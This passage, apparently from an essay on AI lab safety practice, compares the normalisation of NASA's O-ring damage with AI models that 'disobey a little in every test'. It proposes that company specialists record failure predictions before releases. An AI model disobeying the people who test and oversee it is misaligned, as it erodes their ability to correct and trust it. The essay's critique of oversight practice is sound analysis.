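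Waiting for visible failures is sensible if the early ones are small and people learn from them. NASA had small failures too, in the damaged O-rings of earlier flights, but its managers concluded that the damage was acceptable. AI companies have so far reacted better, by tightening their controls after incidents. But a model that disobeys a little in every test could come to seem normal, particularly if each new system card compares its model only with the previous one.

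A better test of the laboratories would be a case where a model passes every safety test but the company's own specialists predict a particular failure, explain why and say what evidence would change their minds. Mills's sources suggest that some employees at both companies are close to making such predictions. If those employees put their predictions in writing before the next release, outsiders could later compare what each company knew with what it did.
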